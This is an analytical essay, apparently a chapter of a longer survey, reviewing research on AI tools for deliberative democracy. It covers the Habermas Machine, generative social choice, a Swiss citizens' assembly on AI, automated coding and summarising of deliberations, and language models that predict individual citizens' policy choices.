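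### Comparison with human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people. In one experiment, 439 people formed 75 groups, and one randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants saw one statement by their mediator and one by the Habermas Machine, and knew only what these statements revealed about the other members' opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

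The machine's lead over amateur mediators is modest. The experiment also left out the critiques, so it compares only first drafts, and a professional who could question people might do better. Length explains part of the result. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. But they still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

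Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary nevertheless mentions higher ratings for "perceived fairness". This may refer to a different question, on which the outsiders judged the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

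The evidence that critiques help is stronger. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the new statements ignored them. Participants still gave higher ranks to the statements that used their critiques.

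### Did the groups come to agree?

To measure agreement, the researchers asked participants before and after the discussions whether they supported a position such as "Taxes are too high". Each group's score was the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60.

The average score rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one in five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

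Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. In 75 groups whose members rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, agreement did not change. Those groups also wrote no critiques, so they spent less time reconsidering the question. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, in an experiment that also had no critiques. This convergence also suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general and not from anything specific to the AI system.

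Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Some may have chosen it because they found it better written than the paragraph they had produced in five minutes. This is a more demanding test of recognition than asking people whether they accept a record, because participants had an alternative in their own words. It doesn't show whether they would also have preferred another group's statement on the same question to their own.

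### How much weight do minorities get?

The group began divided in 77 per cent of rounds. To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They drew a line between "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree" for each question, then placed every opinion and group statement along it.

On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group. On a scale where the minority's opinion is 0 and the majority's is 1, the initial statements lay at about 0.71, which gives the minority a weight of about 0.29, equal to its share of the group. After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36, presumably because the majority had less to criticise in the initial statements.

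This is encouraging for proportion, but the measure is rough. The positions it assigned to people's own opinions explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. A statement can also lie at the right point on the line without giving the minority's reasons. For example, "We support a small tax rise" falls between two camps but leaves out why one of them opposes any rise.

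People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, depending on the set of groups. The final text gave dissenters extra weight, though somewhat fewer people dissented after the discussion.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to select 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social background and region. They met online for three weekly sessions of an hour in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions they found some evidence of this:

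| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, though that rise could be due to chance.

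Separate groups may move the same way because people tend to reach similar conclusions once they have heard the arguments, as Habermas would expect, or because all the groups used the same software. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position were more likely to adopt it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI had not caused the shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate was in the direction that bias would produce, and a test on about 125 group discussions could easily miss a small effect. The check also covered only how far each statement leaned, not which arguments it used. Groups that discussed the same nine questions with human mediators would have made a better comparison.

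The event had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, which real citizens' assemblies use to inform their members. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of that belief.

### A slate that represents everyone in proportion

One statement cannot represent people who have nothing in common. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore produce several, which may contradict each other. Their method puts two kinds of query to a language model:

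- **A discriminative query** names a person and a statement. The answer is a prediction of how that person would rate the statement.
- **A generative query** names a set of people and a number $r$. The answer is a new statement whose $r$-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible.

The number $r$ sets how many people the statement must appeal to. With 100 people and $r=100$, the query is for a text that even the least satisfied person can tolerate. With $r=20$, it is for a text that some group of 20 people like as much as possible, whatever the other 80 think.

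To choose five statements for 100 people, the method starts with a generative query for $r=20$. It adds the resulting statement to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like it best, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

If the answers to the queries are correct, the slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements and $u_i(s)$ person $i$'s rating of statement $s$. The condition requires a way of matching people to statements so that each statement gets $n/k$ people (rounded up or down). Write $m(i)$ for person $i$'s statement. The matching must leave no group $S$, statement $s$ and rating $\theta$ for which

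$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(s)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(m(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

If a group is large enough to earn a statement, there must be no statement, on the slate or not, that all its members rate above the highest rating any of them gives their own assigned statement.

To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the first of its members whom the method set aside. Just before that step, no one in the group had been set aside, so the generative query could have returned the group's favoured statement, which at least 20 people rated $\theta$ or higher. The statement it returned did at least as well by this measure, so the 20 people set aside with it, including this member, must have rated it $\theta$ or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

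### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 60 of the 100 people hold one view and 40 hold another, and nobody sees any merit in a statement from the other side. Each statement on a slate of five has to represent 20 people. The larger camp fills three groups of 20 and the smaller camp fills two, so the method produces three statements for the first and two for the second. Other slates fail:

| Statements for the 60 | Statements for the 40 | People left with a statement they reject | Balanced justified representation? |
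|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 40 of the 40 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 20 of the 40 | No |
| **3** | **2** | **None** | **Yes** |
| 2 | 3 | 20 of the 60 | No |
| 1 | 4 | 40 of the 60 | No |

Choosing the five most popular statements would produce the first row. Choosing by a bridging score would exclude every statement here, since none has support in both camps.

The word "balanced" matters because an older condition, justified representation, only requires that a group of 20 with a common view is not left without any statement its members like. That condition would accept every row except the first, even the last, where two-fifths of the people get four-fifths of the slate.

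The guarantee has limits even in theory. A group of 19 people has no claim to a statement, because the threshold is 20. A minority of 10 per cent can be guaranteed a statement only if the slate has at least ten. A group also loses its claim if even one member is satisfied, because the condition counts only groups in which everybody is worse off.

### The chatbot pilot

Fish and colleagues tried the method in November 2023 with funding from OpenAI. They asked 100 US residents, matched to the population by age, gender and race, how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Participants answered open questions and rated how well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "perfectly".

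GPT-4 answered the discriminative queries using a participant's answers and example ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings it predicted as likely for a new statement. When they hid one of the six example ratings and had GPT-4 predict it from the rest, the prediction was typically within one step of the actual rating. This is a modest result on a five-point scale, because always guessing the fourth point, "mostly", would also be within one step for everyone who had answered "somewhat", "mostly" or "perfectly".

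The generative queries were harder. When GPT-4 received everyone's opinions at once, it tended to write bland statements meant to please them all, and its output changed with the order of the people. The researchers therefore had it write candidates for various subsets, such as one person and the five to fifteen others with the most similar views. They then used discriminative queries to pick the best candidate. Four of the five final statements came from these like-minded groups.

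The slate had four statements on privacy and users' control over their data, and one on avoiding false information. The repetition results from proportional representation. When the researchers read the answers themselves, 72 of the 100 participants had mentioned privacy or control. Truthfulness came up in 48 answers, but only 16 of these mentioned neither privacy nor control, so one statement in five on false information seems about right.

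To validate the slate, the researchers asked 100 new people to rate its statements. They then matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the total rating. Of the 100 people, 75 said their matched statement captured their opinion perfectly, 18 said mostly, and 7 gave a lower rating. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than the one they were matched to.

These figures also limit how badly the slate could violate balanced justified representation. People who are already "perfectly" represented can't be made better off, so a valid complaint would require 20 of the other 25 people to prefer the same missing statement, which seems unlikely.

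Using new people makes this a better test than asking participants about cards they had helped to write. But the pilot did not compare the slate with one written without public input. Before anybody answered, GPT-4 had written an example statement that chatbots should always let users opt out of personalisation. In the first survey, 49 of the 100 participants said this statement captured their opinion perfectly. The two surveys prepared people differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but five such statements might have come close to 75 per cent.

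The topic was also easy, because most people like privacy and control. The requirement that each statement represent 20 people never forced anyone to accept a statement they liked less. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how the method handles a divided public like the 60 and the 40.

### Imperfect predictions and a budget of words

The first version fixed the number of statements but not their length, and its guarantee assumed perfect predictions. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call the first version largely a proof of concept and change both features.

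In their version, called PROSE, the organisers set a word budget and each person controls an equal share of it. In one test, 41 people shared 164 words, or four words each, so five people's shares covered a 20-word statement. If nine people out of ten hold one view, statements of that view must fill nine-tenths of the slate, so a reader can quickly see which opinion is more common.

The new guarantee weakens as the predictions get worse. Suppose that:

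- predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ levels;
- the statements the model writes may be up to $\delta$ levels less satisfying than the best possible ones;
- they attract at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best ones would;
- the model searches only texts up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length.

A group then has a guaranteed claim only if it is $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large as before and its members would gain more than $2\beta+\delta$ levels. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $\mu=0.9$, a group that would have needed 20 members needs 28. If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 1, its members must stand to gain more than three levels, which is a large gain on a six-level scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the limit of $2\beta+\delta$. In their simulations, violations were much smaller than this worst case.

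*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. The mathematics is right, but a guarantee for real people also depends on four error rates that nobody knows exactly.

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on patients' reviews of medicines and on comments that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had posted on Polis about improving their city. For the city, the results were as follows:

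| Method | Average rating (1 to 6) | Share of test statements that revealed a violation |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.54 | 5% |
| GPT-4o reads all the comments and writes a slate | 3.06 | 13% |
| One statement for each cluster of similar comments | 2.79 | 37% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 2.76 | 22% |
| GPT-4o knows only the topic | 2.54 | 32% |

GPT-4o predicted all of these ratings, none of which came from residents, using a more expensive procedure than the one inside PROSE. The researchers used a separate procedure so that PROSE would not be graded by its own predictions. They found that the two procedures agreed rather poorly, so at least one must be an unreliable guide to people's opinions.

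The last row gives the comparison that the chatbot pilot lacked, and here reading people's comments clearly helped. Reading comments helped less when they were reviews of an obesity drug. PROSE averaged 3.39 in that case, and GPT-4o, which had read no reviews, scored 3.15. That difference could be due to chance.

### Agreement that hides conflict

A system that rewards statements for being easy to endorse may favour wording that leaves disagreements unresolved, as happened with some of the principles in Anthropic's public constitution. In their review, Tessler and colleagues concede that a large group might end up with a short, bland statement. The 2024 experiments ease this concern only for groups of five.

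The review mainly replies that common ground does not require agreement about what to do. It can consist of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation without believing them deeply. A good statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give it an agenda for the next discussion. This is a sensible aim, but the experiments did not measure it. Participants were asked whether they personally agreed with the statement, so anyone who endorsed it only as a fair summary was not answering the question asked.

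The review suggests scaling up by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. However, a view held by three people at every table, or 300 residents in all, could be left out of all 100 first-round statements and would then be absent from the second round.

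A slate keeps such a conflict visible, but it can also leave out a compromise. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person rates her own favourite statement 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate a compromise 2. Balanced justified representation requires the two favourites. Fish and colleagues consider this the right result, because a slate should show exactly how opinions differ. Someone who has to write a policy for both people would probably rather know about the compromise. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that explicit aggregation rules impose a particular account of representation.

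### Predicted votes and real consent

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens reflect, exchange views and combine them, but should not judge on their behalf. A model that predicts how people would vote comes close to judging for them, and AI agents that deliberate in a person's place go further.

In its published form, the Habermas Machine mostly leaves the decision to participants. They vote on the statements they see and criticise the winner, and the review describes the system's output as a proposal that people can reject. But the reward model's predictions determine which statements participants see, so they can't vote for a compromise that the model wrongly predicts they will dislike.

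The review warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Each person's predicted ranking has the same weight in the simulated election, but someone whose ranking is mostly wrong has little influence on the result. The review proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking further questions when the model is uncertain. The 2024 procedure included neither step.

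The chatbot pilot gave its first 100 participants less control, because they never saw the statements based on their answers. The second survey shows that the slate suited other Americans, but it can't show whether the original participants accepted what GPT-4 wrote for them.

Participants may also try to manipulate the predictions. The review notes that the Habermas Machine relies on people being sincere, and that some could learn to influence it through repeated use. Its treatment of critiques might encourage this, because if complaints shift the revised statement towards the person who complains, even somebody who is fairly satisfied has a reason to object. The experiments had no political stakes, so they don't show how often people would do this when a real policy depended on the result.

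Another concern is that people lose something by not meeting. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Private mediation protects people from social pressure, and the review reports that participants in the 2024 experiments often said they had learned about other viewpoints. It also notes that written exchanges through software may not build the trust people need to carry out an agreement together.

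### Prose instead of trade-offs

Both systems produce text, which has limited use as a moral model. For example, a minister cannot learn from the assembly's discussions of asylum how much extra public spending participants would accept in return for easier entry. A table of weights would contain an answer, though it might be wrong. An official or a language model has to interpret a statement to apply it to a new case, as with a written constitution.

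The chatbot slate has the same gap. The survey covered the trade-offs of personalisation, but the slate does not show how much usefulness participants would give up for privacy. One survey scenario concerned whether a chatbot should be gentler when giving distressing information to a depressed user. The statement about truthfulness rules out misleading the user but, as Fish and colleagues note, does not address that question.

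For some purposes this doesn't matter. The review describes common ground as a first step towards a negotiation or a vote, and drafting a party platform or an international agreement requires people to agree on the wording itself. A slate also preserves the share of people behind each view.

Besides helping to choose statements, the reward model could in principle rank policy options for each participant, and a voting rule could then combine the rankings, much as at the food charity. But the researchers trained it to predict which statements people would endorse, and people may endorse a statement in favour of cheaper childcare and still vote against the tax that pays for it. Its predictions about policies would therefore need a separate test against participants' own choices.

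## From a citizens' assembly's discussion to structured data

The virtual assembly that tested the Habermas Machine met for three hours in total and heard no experts. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports the results of a longer assembly, held in November 2025 by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four full days learning about AI, discussing it and writing proposals, all without using AI.

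### Four days of deliberation

Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers invited the people at those addresses to answer a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted draw, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and political position.

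The weighting reduced the share of people with a university-level degree, who made up 44 per cent of respondents and 49 per cent of volunteers, to 37.5 per cent of the assembly. But the weighting couldn't correct for the 90 per cent who never answered. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it.

On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two members of parliament. They then worked in small groups and voted on which issues mattered most, which left eight clusters of issues. On the second weekend they reduced these to five, mostly by merging, and split into five groups, one per issue. Each group set objectives and drafted proposals for policymakers and for society at large. The whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and supervised the final edits on a large screen. The organisers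 count 20 proposals, although the English version appears to list only 19.

In an exit survey of 39 members, satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4 out of 11, and nobody gave a negative rating. This is a strong result for recognition, but members answered at the end of the fourth day, about three months before publication, so they were presumably rating the text they had just approved. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the main expert speaker, Marcel Salathé, co-directs the center that organised the event, and members new to the subject were unlikely to notice anything his presentations left out.

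### One proposal in three forms

One proposal asks policymakers to "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI." It belongs to the issue of work, where one objective is to guarantee dignity, as well as human and financial support, for people who lose their jobs or whose roles change because of AI.

The assembly didn't produce any numbers that could serve as weights. The nearest figures come from the questionnaire, which let people name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting personal data got 36.4 per cent of the answers, while preventing unemployment and supporting workers got 9.1 per cent. The shares for all six priorities add up to 100, so software could use them as weights without conversion. But they come from 734 people who had not yet deliberated, and like the survey-based weight for religion in Czechia, they reflect how many people chose an answer,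 not how much anyone would give up for it. Giving work a weight of 20 per cent because it was one of the assembly's five issues would be no better, since the organisers had asked for five issues and the published list doesn't rank them.

A principle stays closer to the text, and a value in the style of the moral graph stays closer to the objective behind it:

| Form | Possible encoding | What survives | What gets lost |
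|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Supporting workers: 0.09 | A rough priority relative to other goals | Who should pay, when and for what |
| Principle | Choose policies that make providers pay when their AI causes lasting job losses | Who should pay, and both conditions (the losses are lasting and due to AI) | The purpose of the money |
| Value in context | When AI changes somebody's work, attend to their dignity and to whether they have personal and financial support | The purpose | The levy |

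A government could follow the principle and still spend the money on roads. The value would rule that out, and it covers cases that the levy misses, such as a translator who keeps her job but now only corrects a machine's drafts. But somebody who opposes the levy could endorse the value too. The value's wording is also a guess, because nobody asked the members what they pay attention to when they think about work.

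In the principle, "providers" could mean the companies that develop AI systems or those that use them to supply services, and anyone encoding the principle in software would have to choose one meaning. The members formally approved only the French text, so even a careful reading of the English word may not settle what they meant.

None of the three forms records reasons or dissent. The published report also omits the groups' written arguments for their choice of issues, the rejected drafts and the vote counts, so a proposal that passed by 21 votes to 19 would look the same as a unanimous one. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that organisers of other assemblies often pass on only recommendations with more than 75 per cent support. EPFL AI Center mentions no such threshold.

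A database could store each proposal with its objective, its conditions, the arguments on each side and the vote. This would preserve much more, but software would still need a rule for acting on the data. The members might not want software to act on it at all, since their preamble states that they do not support AI making decisions in their place.

### Coding a discussion

Reasons and dissent come up in the discussion itself, so a fuller record has to start from a transcript. This is not always possible; the EPFL members' own ground rules, for example, included keeping group discussions confidential.

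Where transcripts exist, researchers traditionally code them by labelling passages according to a written list of categories called a codebook. Researchers now share this work with language models, as in *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of participatory urban planning. The human coders developed the codebook from the material, then two language models applied it sentence by sentence, and the researchers checked the labels. If both human coders chose the same label and it differed from the model's, their label replaced it. A person settled the remaining disputes.

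Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with a kappa score, as Liscio and colleagues did with their evaluators, because raw percentages can flatter them. Suppose two coders each mark 80 per cent of passages as irrelevant. They would agree on 68 per cent of passages even if they labelled at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 76 per cent, kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.76-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.25,$$

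which means they have achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.

Language models can code text well when the categories are fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models agreed with labels settled by experts 87 to 93 per cent of the time, about as often as the average human coder. Aid organisations often have busy programme staff code interviews with little training, so a model could be more consistent than their current coding. But applying a codebook is easier than creating one, and even a perfect coder will miss a concern that only two speakers raised if the codebook has no category for it.

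Automated coding also makes it practical to study new questions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses a language model to label each statement in a Deliberative Poll by its stance, how well the speaker justified it and whether it added anything new, then relates these labels to changes of opinion in each group. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) traces which suggestions in an assembly's transcripts became recommendations and which the delegates dropped, and reconstructs how each delegate's view changed. Such an analysis could recover the rejected ideas missing from the Swiss report.

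### Mapping the arguments

Codes show what people talked about, but not how their reasons relate to each other. An argument map shows these relations by linking each claim to the claims that support or attack it. One common format, the Issue-Based Information System, has three levels: an issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes earlier projects in which language models built such maps from meeting transcripts and from Polis comments.

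*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes BCause, a discussion platform that clusters similar arguments and drafts policy recommendations from them, with links to the source passages in the transcript. A participant who doubts a recommendation can check whether anybody said it. Arguments that the software left out are harder to find because they have no links.

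In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) use argument maps to detect such omissions. They make one map from a debate and another from its summary, then compare how strongly the arguments in each support a proposal. Every proposal starts at a strength of 0.5, and in their examples every argument starts at 0.2. Two arguments on the same side with strengths $a$ and $b$ combine to $a+b-ab$. The proposal's strength then rises or falls by half the difference between the two sides' combined strengths.

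Suppose one speaker supports the levy because companies that profit from AI should share its costs. Two others object, one because firms would move abroad and one because nobody can prove that AI caused a particular job loss. The objections combine to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, against 0.2 for the supporting argument:

| Arguments included | Strength of the proposal | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| The supporting argument and both objections | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.42 | Net opposition |
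| The supporting argument and one objection | 0.50 | Even |
| The supporting argument only | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 | Net support |

A summary that omits both objections can reverse the balance of the debate even if every sentence in it is accurate. This method can detect that, whereas common automated measures mostly compare wording or meaning. However, the method gives an argument the same strength whether one speaker or thirty made it, unless the researchers adjust the starting scores, which Cunningham and colleagues' framework allows.

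The larger problem is making the map accurate. Three experts in EU politics classified pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as support, attack or neither. They agreed on 76.6 per cent of pairs, with kappa scores between 0.30 and 0.54. The best language model matched their final labels 74 per cent of the time, and the cheaper one that Cunningham and colleagues used to build their maps matched 68 per cent. So an apparent omission may be a link that the model misclassified. Newer models may do better, but they can't be very accurate when experts often disagree about the answer. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls extracting arguments "notoriously difficult" and finds no robust solution so far, though it says language models should open up new approaches.

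Citizens' arguments may be harder to map than those of politicians, who have more practice at arguing. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) addresses this by providing French texts from citizen consultations, some annotated by hand and many more by software, which developers can use to train and test their tools.

### Do summaries represent everyone?

Most readers will never open an argument map, so organisers also need summaries, but people lose information when they write these too. The EPFL AI Center's news article *AI, good servant, bad master* lists a federal office for AI "to secure long-term research funding". The assembly had proposed the research funding separately. It wanted the office to define and carry out a political strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values.

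*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI representatives for citizens, notes that researchers already use language models to summarise deliberations. It cites *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well such summaries represent people and found that they represent minorities less well.

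Zhu and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans to write their opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how somebody with a given opinion would rate a given summary.

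They then had DeliberationJudge score summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, whereas in the chatbot pilot GPT-4's statements had changed with the order of the people.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Second, software picked out texts that were unusual among those with the same stance or topic. The table shows how much lower the minority opinions scored on representation:

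| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans held a different opinion | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Authors of unusual texts | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which is noticeable and slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. A gap of 0.02 would be hard to notice.

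These results depend on DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. That was far better than the best general-purpose model's correlation of roughly 0.20, but it leaves room for bias. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to any opinion that is hesitant or oddly phrased, minorities would appear under-represented even in a fair summary. The random control can't rule this out. Asking people with rare opinions to rate the summaries themselves would be a more direct test. The 4,500 raters had all written an opinion, so the researchers may already have some of the data.

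It is also unclear who the minorities were, because the two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. One person who claimed a minority view on tariffs had written that she wasn't sure and that more data was needed, as had many others. One of the unusual texts praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race, an argument that a municipality might reasonably leave out of a two-page summary. Leaving out the objections of a tenth of the residents would be much more serious, but neither definition isolates a group like that.

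The participants in this study also did not deliberate. Each wrote one text and never met the others. In an assembly transcript, one member may speak only twice in four days, and another may abandon a view halfway through. Tests on separate written opinions can't show how well a model would represent either member.

### Who should make sense of the discussion?

Even an accurate summary might do harm, according to Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. They object to giving a language model the transcripts and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Sorting ideas into themes is slow, but members use that time to work out where they agree, settle conflicts and come to regard the result as their own. One facilitator called it "the heart of the process". Another practitioner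 compared the effect of AI to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work, and others had noticed groups lose energy when AI took over the sorting.

This objection concerns what happens to the group, so better models would not answer it. Like the chatbot-drafted values cards, it also casts doubt on testing a system by whether people recognize their own values in its output. Chwalisz and colleagues quote a developer who worries that a system may write something coherent on a person's behalf and present it to them as their own expression.

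The evidence so far consists of practitioners' impressions. Chwalisz and colleagues present the link between members' own effort and the quality of the decision as a hypothesis, and leave measuring the effects of different designs to future work. The Swiss members did all their own sorting and were highly satisfied, which fits the argument, but there was no second assembly with AI summaries for comparison. An organiser could run that comparison cheaply within one assembly by having half the tables sort their own ideas and giving the other half an AI summary. A month later, the organiser could ask members what they had decided and why.

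Chwalisz and colleagues do accept summaries as a first draft for the group to revise. In Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, 40 people held an assembly in seven languages. At the end of the day, each of them received a summary in their own language, written with the software Dembrane and reviewed by a facilitator. Without it, many members could not have read one another's notes. Dembrane is also testing a map that connects similar arguments, placing unusual ones at the edges and those that combine several topics near the middle. Members can explore it and draw their own conclusions, and a rare argument stays visible instead of disappearing into a theme. (One of the paper's four authors co-founded Dembrane and runs it.)

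The objection is weaker for larger groups. In France, 33,922 people took part in the Make.org consultation *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, which ended in October 2025. They submitted 1,025 proposals and cast 102,236 votes, about three each, and an algorithm grouped the most popular ideas into seven themes. The participants never met, so the algorithm didn't replace work they would have done together. The realistic alternatives were to pay a team to read the proposals or to leave most of them unread.

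Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI because summarising and clustering thousands of contributions would otherwise require teams of trained staff, whereas with software each additional participant adds only a little computing time. They warn that the results often under-represent minority views, citing Zhu and colleagues among others. This risk is greatest where the tools are most useful, because nobody is likely to notice a missing argument in a consultation of 34,000 people, whereas in an assembly of 40 the person who made it can point out the omission.

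### Values and technical questions

How much of an assembly's output belongs in a moral model also depends on what its members were equipped to judge. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue those values, and that they can also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident calls for speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share, so Xiyue would leave it to experts. In an emergency, officials would respond within limits an assembly had helped set beforehand.

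Some of the Swiss proposals combine a value judgement with an engineering question. The members want a label that proves a human made a work, and they suggest a tamper-proof digital signature, for example one using blockchain. The wish to tell human work from AI output is a value judgement, but four days of deliberation give the members no special authority on whether a blockchain would help. A structured record should therefore store the aim and the method separately, so that engineers can replace the method without overruling the assembly.

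The levy is harder to divide into questions of fact and questions of value. Economists can study whether AI caused a particular job loss, but how sure they must be before a provider has to pay is a question of values, since a strict standard lets off some companies that caused job losses and a loose one charges some that did not. The assembly could have settled this standard, the size of the levy, and how much innovation members would give up for it, but its proposals do not address any of them. Organisers who want data that software can use for trade-offs would have to put those trade-offs on the agenda.

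## AI agents that speak for individual citizens

The Swiss assembly took four days of each member's time, and few people could spend that long on every decision that affects them. An AI agent could argue or vote in a person's place. The agent would serve as the person's moral model, and would have to predict what they would say about proposals the person has never seen.

### Predicting a person's policy choices

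In an early test based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website compared pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the left-wing candidate Lula and the right-wing candidate Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used the resulting 8,719 choices by 267 people to fine-tune and test six existing language models. Each model learned from the choices of half the participants and then predicted those of the other half, given only characteristics such as their age, education and political orientation.

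The best model, Llama 2, predicted 77 per cent of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70 per cent. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons than the simple rule that people always prefer policies from their own side's programme. When both policies came from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction, the models were still right 65 to 77 per cent of the time.

The models therefore learned something beyond party lines, but they may have learned only which policies were popular, not what individuals wanted. The researchers did not report how accurate it would have been to always predict the more popular policy. All six models predicted liberal and college-educated participants better than the rest. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the two policies swapped places.

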